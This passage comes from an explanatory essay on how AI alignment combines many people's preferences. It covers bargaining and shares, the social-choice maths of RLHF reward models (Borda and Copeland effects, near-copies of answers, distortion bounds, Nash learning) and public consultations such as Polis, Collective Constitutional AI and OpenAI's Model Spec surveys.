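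Communities could hold shares too. Nozick imagined a society of many communities, each with its own way of life, which people could join or leave. A town with strict rules about books could exist beside one with no such rules. But the freedom to leave protects people only if they know about other places and can get there, so it does little for a child in a fanatical town. The community's share might even give its leaders more power over her.

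People also have to agree on the size of the shares. A commenter on Arbital imagines becoming dictator of the world and wanting to be fair, but says that redistributing everything equally would anger those who lost out, and leaving everything as it is would anger others. The commenter adds that a much richer world would settle most quarrels if people wanted only happy, normal lives, but that many people care about what happens to the world as a whole. Cake-cutting guarantees hold only for people who care about their own piece and not about what others do with theirs.

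A hostile member can exploit this. Suppose Bob uses his share to create digital minds and make them suffer. Dev is safe in his own share, but he cannot bear what Bob is doing, so he gives Bob part of it to make him stop. The more Dev cares about others, the more Bob can demand. The remedy is to give the new minds rights inside Bob's share, but this limits the independence that separate shares were meant to provide.

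### Bargaining from a safer starting point

Dale and Saad also favour a parliamentary approach to alignment and suggest ways to develop and test it. Bargaining can produce deals that fixed rules would not. If each of Sen's readers starts with the right to decide whether he reads the book, the lewd man will read it. The two can then agree that the prude will read it instead, which both prefer. Sen objected that someone would have to make sure the prude really read it. A powerful AI could easily do that, but few liberals would want an AI to monitor people's reading.

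How much bargaining protects one person depends on what happens if the talks fail. A heretic may accept a terrible offer if the fallback is a random dictator, but if it is a safe share worth 0.5 to her, she can turn down anything worse. Yudkowsky agreed that the danger was more than enough reason to drop the random dictator as the fallback. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

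A safer fallback doesn't make the bargain equal. Someone who can wait will usually get better terms than someone who needs medicine tomorrow, and someone who is hard to please can hold out for more. Designers could rule out bluffing by requiring delegates to report what people really want, but this would not stop the fanatics, because they really do want to hurt others.

People strong enough to ignore the agreement also have to accept it. A commenter on Cederborg's 2023 post notes that negotiation works only when each party expects to do better with it than without it, and that a powerful group may expect to do better by killing the minority who disagree and negotiating with the rest. The rules of a parliament of delegates can remove that option inside the AI, but not for governments still deciding whether to let anyone build such an AI.

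## How language-model training combines raters' preferences

Companies that train language models combine many people's preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from raters' choices how to score answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of learning from preferences is in effect a rule for making collective decisions, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

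### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point for A raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the best fit gives A a lead of about 0.41, because the formula then predicts 60%.

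The formula treats the other 40 choices as random error, even if those raters simply disagreed.

The second stage adjusts the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the answer's score. The symbol π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to its possible answers, and π₀ stands for those probabilities before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β makes the penalty for moving smaller, so training shifts the probabilities further toward high-scoring answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β · r) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

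If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, which matches the raters. This rises to 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10, so a modest majority among raters can become near unanimity in the trained model's answers. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse and cite research in which fine-tuning reduced the variety of models' answers.

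### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The 100 people who shared an assistant are an example with more than two possible answers. The 55 supporters of assisted dying ranked arguing for legalisation (A) first, setting out both sides (B) second and declining to answer (C) last. The 45 opponents ranked B first, C second and A last. If a reward model learns from everyone's choice between each pair of answers, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

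| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every predicted win rate is wrong, and the scores imply that most people prefer B to A. But each option's predicted win rates add up to the correct total. B actually wins 45% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, and the predicted rates are 63% and 82%, so both pairs add up to 145.

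At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins always equal its actual wins. If an answer won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit, and if it won less often, lowering its score would. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most actual wins, which are those with the highest Borda counts, get the highest scores. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929, in work on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for raters who differ in ways the reward model has no information about.

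This theorem applies to idealised training, with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models must score answers that nobody has rated, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable. B wins here because it is nobody's last choice, and its win is a reasonable outcome for an assistant that both sides have to use. Halpern and colleagues report the standard criticism that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

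Favoring broadly acceptable answers does not protect a small group with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for American college applicants, most of them well off. The well-off users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 users each gain 1 unit of utility when the assistant leaves the grant out, and 20 users each lose 10. The total loss of 200 exceeds the total gain of 80, but leaving the grant out still wins by 80 votes to 20.

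Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment on real preference data, in which some raters were instructed to prefer helpful and honest answers and others to prefer answers that refused harmful requests. An ordinary reward model merges the two standards into one score. Theirs estimated a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range indicated that the standards conflicted. When they penalised answers with a wide range, the reward model was much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. This supports their diagnosis in a real system, though the disagreement came from different instructions, not different values.

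### Reducing the labels to majority votes

Developers often ask several raters about the same pair of answers, keep the majority's choice and discard the minority's as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems are trained this way. The reward model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote (the Copeland rule) instead of by Borda count. Among the 100 people, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first instead of B.

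Using majority labels can therefore change what the assistant does, even though it looks like data cleaning. Its advantage is that the Copeland rule never passes over an answer that beats every rival head to head, while the Borda count can, as it did with A. But a majority of 55 counts for as much as a majority of 100. In the cycle among Carla, Dev and Ewa, each policy beats one rival, so majority labels leave a three-way tie.

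### Adding a copy

Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then adds B′, a slightly worse copy of B. The 60 rank the answers A, B, B′ and the 40 rank them B, B′, A. A now gets 120 Borda points, B gets 60 + 80 = 140, and B′ gets 40. B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Majority labels would have prevented this, since A still beats both B and B′ by 60 to 40.

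The Borda count has this weakness in elections too, but it is more pressing with language models because they produce so many near-copies. The same argument may appear in a short version, a long version and a reordered version. Developers can easily delete exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to find. Someone who wanted to influence the reward model could also add copies on purpose.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard training is sensitive to near-copies of answers. Their remedy represents each answer as a point in a space and weights it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In one example, the space is a square, and answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the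 third answer splits most of that answer's region between the two. The pair's combined weight is 0.42, and the other answers' weights drop slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 70% prefer B to C. If each option's score is the sum of the percentages who prefer it to each alternative, A leads B by 115 points to 110. Adding a copy of C gives B another 70 points and A only 55, so B leads by 180 to 170. The remedy is to split the weight that C had alone between the two copies, which puts A back in the lead.

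The remedy would still have left A behind B in the first example. Procaccia and colleagues assume that raters choose almost at random between near-copies, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies when two answers are almost equally good. But all 100 raters judged B′ worse than B. With weights of ½ for A and ¼ for each version of B, and counting an answer's comparison with itself as a draw, B wins 57.5% of its weighted comparisons, against 55% for A. A copy can therefore still help the original even when every rater recognises the copy as inferior.

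The weights also depend on how the designer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues use distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two answers about assisted dying might use nearly the same words and differ only in whether they mention pressure on frail patients. If the measure treats them as copies, they share the influence of one answer; otherwise, they have more influence together. Halpern and colleagues say that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with the problem of deciding when two answers are close. The designer also has to specify the whole space of possible answers.

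Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played the raters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After near-copies were added, the highest-scoring topic under standard training changed from romance to art, while the results of the weighted version hardly changed. The experiment shows that copies can change the result, but the researchers draw no conclusion about how often this happens in practice.

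### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda result gives every answer its own score. A working reward model instead calculates scores from features of the text, so that it can judge new answers. The simplest kind, a linear model, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, even if it learns from the raters' complete rankings.

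In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this with a single rater, whose preferences are automatically unanimous. In a numerical version of the example, answers K, L and M differ in detail and accuracy. The rater gives detail a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 1. Training searches for the best weights whose squares add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Rater's score | Learned score |
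|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Two of the three comparisons involve K, which differs from the others mainly in its level of detail. The model can make those two choices much more probable by scoring K far above the others, so it puts nearly all its weight on detail (about 1.00, against 0.06 for accuracy). As a result, it scores M below L, although the rater prefers M.

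Disagreements among several raters can have the same effect as the limit on the weights. If raters disagree about a pair of answers, a large gap between the answers' scores would make some of the raters' choices very improbable, so training keeps the gap small. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly and the two answers in every pair are the same distance apart. Choosing pairs better may therefore help more than using a more complicated model, though the scores can still contradict a majority.

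Thousands of raters rarely all agree on which answer is better. But some developers use constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers according to written principles. Three principles, treated as voters, will often agree. Even then, an answer that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another could get the lower score.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, looked for such reversals in a real dataset that recorded each rater's choices. Their method of training a linear model reversed 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences in total than the standard method. So the problem occurs outside examples built to produce it, but the total does not separate unanimous preferences from bare majorities, and commercial reward models are more complex. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect value in the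 original 2024 proof but say it can be corrected without changing the result.

### One comparison or two

Most of these methods use only the share of raters who prefer one answer to another. If each rater compares A and B once and the result is 50–50, the raters may all be indifferent and picking at random, or half may strongly want A and the other half strongly want B. The data would look the same in both cases, however many raters took part.

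Which explanation is correct may not matter for total utility, but it does for other goals. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities, favours the first answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A designer who wants to avoid dividing people has to know which situation applies.

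Having each rater also compare two answers to a similar prompt that raises the same issue can reveal whether raters are indifferent or divided. If they are indifferent, a rater's two choices will match about half the time, whereas if they are split into two committed camps, the choices will nearly always match. Halpern and colleagues report proving that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater in the population and how common each type is. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide can also help. But developers have to record which choices came from the same person, and pooling the labels destroys that information.

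### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly RLHF can do if the goal is high average utility. It uses distortion, defined here as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method achieves. It assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably people pick the answer they like better. The table gives the bounds on distortion for three values of η, with unlimited data and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

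| η | How often a rater picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column is (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η), and the fourth is its square. The third column applies when each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. RLHF's true worst-case distortion lies between the two columns, and for large η it is at least about twice the lowest possible distortion.

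More reliable raters make the problem worse. When raters hesitate, we can infer something about how strongly they feel from how often they choose each option. But perfectly consistent raters make the same choice whether they care a little or a great deal.

Suppose η is 5 and there are many answers, one of which is special. For 20% of people, the special answer is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. For the remaining 80%, the special answer is worth 0 and all the others are worth 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority nearly always picks it and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so it wins about half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but no one could identify it from the win rates.

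The penalty for moving away from the original model can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers, a, b and c. Most people like c best, and most of the comparisons involve it. A tiny minority loves b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does. This gives b a higher score than a, although a has a far higher average utility. The ranking of a and b would do no harm if the model could learn to give c, but if the original model almost never gives c, the penalty prevents that, and training favours b over a. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with η. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover very different answers from those the original model usually gives. It is an open question whether the same thing can happen when the two sets of answers match.

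Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not using scores. It aims for a model whose answers people would prefer, on average, at least as often as those of any rival model. In practice the model improves by competing against versions of itself. For a single prompt and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a random choice among answers that no other lottery beats on average. In the cycle among Carla, Dev and Ewa, the maximal lottery gives each policy a one-in-three chance. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning always achieves the lowest distortion in the table, even with the penalty.

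That makes it the better method for average utility in the worst case, but it does not protect minorities. If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it, however much the minority dislikes it. The method also does not fully solve the problem of copies. Exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee to groups within the population, including overlapping groups. Their method can give members of different groups different answers if the system knows which groups each person belongs to. They tested it on ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to check the results. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared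 with 1.28 under Nash learning. The ratings came from real people, but choosing a coffee is much simpler than answering an open-ended question, and a person's choice affects nobody else.

Apart from the coffee test, these results are theorems. They set limits on what could go wrong but do not measure how much current assistants lose. They also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula to users' choices between answers from two unnamed models. The top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

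### Raters and the opinions of models

All of this assumes that the raters have already been chosen. According to Conitzer and colleagues, by 2024 some research teams had recruited raters through the online labour markets Mechanical Turk and Upwork, others had hired them through companies such as Scale AI and Lionbridge, and a few had built their own platforms. This list does not include the raters' age, country, religion or politics. Smart and colleagues found that research papers often omit these details too.

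Measurements of the finished models are more informative. In the 2025 *MillStone* test, language models favoured medical aid in dying almost without exception, unlike the British public. Strong optimisation for raters' preferences could turn a clear majority among raters into near unanimity in the models. But the near unanimity may also come from the vast amount of text the models learned from before any rater saw their answers, or from rules that developers add. In the 2026 audit of political alignment, refusal rates on abortion varied widely, and company policy seems a likelier cause than differences between raters.

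Neither test can separate these influences. A developer could separate them by training copies of the same model on the choices of different groups of raters and comparing the copies' answers on assisted dying. The developer would need to know who made each choice, and this information also makes a second comparison from the same rater useful.

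## Asking a representative public

Raters choose between finished answers, and few learn what rules their choices imply. A developer can instead ask members of the public how an AI should behave. The organisers recruit participants, decide what to ask them, let them discuss or vote, select the statements with enough support, and turn these into something a model can learn from. The developer then decides whether to use the result. Participants control only part of this process, so the organisers' choices can matter as much as the votes.

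### How Polis looks for agreement

Polis is an online tool for large consultations. Participants read short statements, mostly written by other participants, and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but cannot reply to one another, so they have little opportunity to argue.

The software then groups people who tend to vote alike. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most, so that each person becomes a point on a flat map. A procedure called k-means places a few centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The groups come from the votes alone, so nobody has to name a party or a religion.

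In 2015, Taiwan's government was deciding how to regulate UberX, a service in which drivers without taxi licences carried passengers. Volunteers and officials put the question to the public through vTaiwan, a consultation process that used Polis. Voters split into one group that favoured Uber and another that sided with the taxi drivers. Because a statement stood out only if both groups agreed with it, attacking the other side gained nothing, and people began to write about shared concerns such as passenger insurance. Officials took the points of agreement to a public meeting with Uber and the taxi companies, and later drew on them when writing new rules for app-based taxis.

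Audrey Tang, who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, called the result "coherent blended volition", after Goertzel and Pitt's proposal. The name partly fits because people did the blending themselves. But Goertzel and Pitt's version needed everyone's consent. Polis looks for strong support in each group, so a taxi driver who rejected every popular statement could not have stopped the process.

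### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, used Polis to write a constitution, the set of principles that constitutional AI relies on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not allow them to match for race.

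They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But that figure suggests the filter may have excluded a large minority of adults, and an assistant's rules can affect people who have never heard of the assistant.

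The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense and insults. They also removed proposals that a constitution could not carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

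This gave the organisers a good deal of influence over the agenda. They reply that they set the moderation rules in advance, rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could, and published the data. They also doubt that 21 examples made much difference among 275 statements. The examples were a small share of the total, but they were meant to show participants what a suitable statement looked like, and in pilots without them participants often wrote things the organisers couldn't use.

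Huang and colleagues selected principles using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had found two opinion groups, and a statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other that agrees. They kept statements that scored about 0.723 or higher. The table scores three invented statements using the reported group sizes of 708 and 386, which add up to slightly more than the stated sample.

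| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 90% | 90% | **0.81** |
| G | 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 |
| H | 80% | 92% | 84% | **0.74** |

G has more supporters than H but fails, because two fifths of the smaller group do not agree with it. This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. A large group cannot impose a principle on a smaller one if Polis has recognised the smaller one as a group. But F passes although one person in ten does not agree with it, and those people could all belong to the same religion. If their other votes resemble everyone else's, the software spreads them across the two groups and the score doesn't protect them. A minority also cannot get its own principle adopted without the majority's support.

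The score also depends on the number of groups. If the software had sorted the same people into five groups and 90% of each had agreed with F, its score would have been 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and F would have failed.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. Huang and colleagues expected training to work best with a document of similar length, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. Scores near the cut-off are rough because each statement received about 139 votes on average, of which roughly 49 would have come from the smaller group. If 85% of each group agreed with a statement, its true score would be 0.72, but the measured score could easily fall anywhere between about 0.62 and 0.83 by chance. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably decided whether some statements were included.

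Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

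The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

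On political questions, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion, across groups from the most conservative to the most liberal. Huang and colleagues think the reason is that the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. So the rules people want an assistant to follow can differ from their own opinions. Someone who wants assisted dying legalised may still want an assistant that sets out both sides, and a model trained to copy public opinion would not give her that.

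Participants agreed on most statements. On half of the statements, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed differed by at least 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign of common ground that could cross party lines, but they concede that people may accept a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Carla and Ewa could both vote for unbiased answers about assisted dying but disagree over whether a warning about pressure on frail patients is bias or relevant information. The constitution doesn't rank principles that conflict, so the model has to settle such cases itself.

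It is also unclear how closely the model follows each principle. The comparison shows that changing the constitution changed the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

To make broad principles more precise, *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set objectives and experts write detailed rules to achieve them. Experts are better placed to say what helps a person in a mental health crisis, for example, but the more detail they add, the less of the final text the public has seen.

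### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collect values instead of rules, and distinguish values from preferences, goals and norms. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in a given situation and writes the answer on a "values card". Participants then compare cards and judge whether a person who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. Their judgments form a moral graph, in which each link connects a value to another that people consider wiser in a particular situation.

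Suppose a patient asks an assistant about ending her life. One card might recommend making sure she knows the law, and another, helping her find out whether her wish comes from treatable pain, fear or settled conviction. If most participants think moving from the first card to the second is a gain in wisdom, the graph records the link, and a model could learn to act on the second value with such patients.

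This resembles a small part of CEV, since it asks people which changes in themselves they would welcome. The participants make the judgement, so no AI has to predict it. The trial asked 500 Americans about three divisive questions, including one about abortion advice. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair. The trial produced a graph for training models but did not train one, so the graph's effect on an assistant's behaviour has not yet been tested.

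Asking people to judge wisdom does not remove the problems of voting, because majority judgements about three cards can still form a Condorcet cycle. A majority may also mistake familiar values for wise ones. Klingefjord and colleagues are more worried about the alternative, in which AI systems serve only their operators and would obey even orders to wage war or make addictive products. That is a good argument for giving models some values beyond obedience, but it does not show that this graph is the best source of them.

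### An AI that writes the group's statement

Polis can select only statements that somebody has written, while the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Participants give their opinions on a question. A language model then drafts several statements for the whole group, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines these rankings using a voting rule based on majority comparisons. Participants criticise the leading draft, and the language model revises it. Goertzel and Pitt had imagined an AI moderator much like this one in 2012.

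Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people. Small British groups discussed Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage, climate change and universal childcare. They found that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together after mediation, whereas groups that only shared opinions with one another did not become less divided.

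A shared statement can easily leave out the minority's reasons. Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine did not simply follow the majority, and that its statements featured dissenting voices prominently. Dissenters can also use the round of criticism to try to restore a missing argument. But including an objection is easier than acting on it. Carla and Ewa might both approve a statement that any law on assisted dying must protect frail patients from pressure, without settling whether Parliament should pass the bill.

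The convergence is also hard to interpret. People may have understood one another better, or a well-written statement may have persuaded them that the group had reached a reasonable view. *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on the website of the computing journal CACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. People who argue face to face may come to trust each other, and a good summary cannot replace that trust, but a written process can include far more people than a meeting can. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well such tools perform, so it is too early to say how much is lost when they replace face-to-face debate.

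The experiments trained a mediator and did not change the rules of a general-purpose assistant. A developer could use the same process to draft those rules, but would still have to decide which questions to ask the groups.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic input to AI, and said that the results would not, at least at first, bind its decisions. The moral graph was one of the projects it funded. OpenAI later set up its own research on "collective alignment" to connect public input to its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. By February 2025, it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI conceded in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, though they informed some changes.

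In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* described a larger survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. This sample is much broader than one of Americans alone, but it leaves out most of the world's population. The Collective Intelligence Project has also moved beyond the United States with Global Dialogues, a recurring survey about AI that covers dozens of countries.

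OpenAI had each participant review 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, rank four possible answers to each and explain the ranking. It did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Ranking answers avoids a weakness of the American exercise, whose participants voted on principles without seeing how a model would apply them. But OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, so participants could only respond to the choices it offered.

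A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI took the result as a sign of broad support, but the same figure could arise in very different ways. If 80% of participants preferred the same answer in every comparison, a model that always chose the majority's answer would score 80%, and no single set of rules could do better. A model would also score 80% if it matched everyone on four comparisons out of five and nobody on the fifth, but then a change to the rules could satisfy everyone. OpenAI adds that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, which may have raised the agreement.

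OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and checked whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want an assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher cannot read millions of responses. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

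### Which changes OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it accepted a change on political content for a broad audience but did not accept proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the process led to several improvements in the September 2025 update, which also included larger changes from other sources, such as rules for AI agents.

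The company's main reason for keeping the final say is that a survey of individual preferences cannot reveal some kinds of harm. A person who asks for one persuasive leaflet does not see what happens when a campaign orders a million, each adapted to its reader. This is a good reason not to adopt every popular proposal automatically, but it less clearly justifies leaving the decision to the company, since independent experts or a second panel could also weigh such risks.

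OpenAI's later handling of the erotica proposal shows how little the survey constrained it. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (2026) reports that the company's advisory board unanimously opposed the plan in January, after OpenAI had told the board it meant to go ahead. The company postponed the launch in March. Blaze Media's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI later shelved the plan indefinitely, after staff and investors had raised concerns. That decision may have been sensible, but neither the public nor the advisers had the power to make it.

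### Who writes the governing documents

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from research, product, safety, legal and other departments approves each update. The company says that public feedback from comment forms, published criticism and organised consultations has led to many changes. But people choose whether to fill in a comment form, so the views of those who do may be far from those of a representative sample.

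The company's interests also shape the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. A public panel might accept that goal, since a developer can't help anyone if it goes bankrupt, but it probably wouldn't rank it as highly as preventing serious harm to people.

OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI still writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. OpenAI invited the public to comment on the values and the trade-offs between them only after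 it had chosen the values.

The new version also addresses extrapolation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells the model to help people reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A model may warn Fred that he could regret an angry email, but he decides whether to send it. This is close to Goertzel's view of Fred's marriage, and far from letting an AI act on humanity's predicted wishes.

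A few people wrote most of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. The philosopher Amanda Askell was its main author, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of the Model Spec. A document about character may be harder to write by public vote, because people can approve individual rules more easily than a whole personality.

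The American consultation affected models that many people used. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the public constitution on respect for disability rights. But this was only one principle from a document with 95 ideas, and Anthropic chose which one to take.

### Influence over defaults

In its account of the 2025 survey, OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt proposed changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, rank above defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. The public therefore has the most influence over behaviour that users can already change themselves.

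Defaults still matter a lot because many people never change them. If an assistant sets out both sides on assisted dying unless a user asks for an argument, most users will probably see both sides. Cederborg's example of the fanatics gives a good reason to protect some hard rules from a vote. But a hard rule can also protect the company, and the public cannot remove such a rule.

A developer could make a consultation partly binding. Before the vote, it could promise to adopt any default that wins a stated level of support in every opinion group, or else publish its safety or legal reason for refusing and let an independent panel review that reason. The participants would also need to approve the final wording. This promise would make it harder for the developer to refuse, but the process would still produce one default for everyone, including those who voted against it. OpenAI acknowledges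 that for some disagreements no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several, each reflecting a different set of values.

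## Keeping disagreement instead of averaging it

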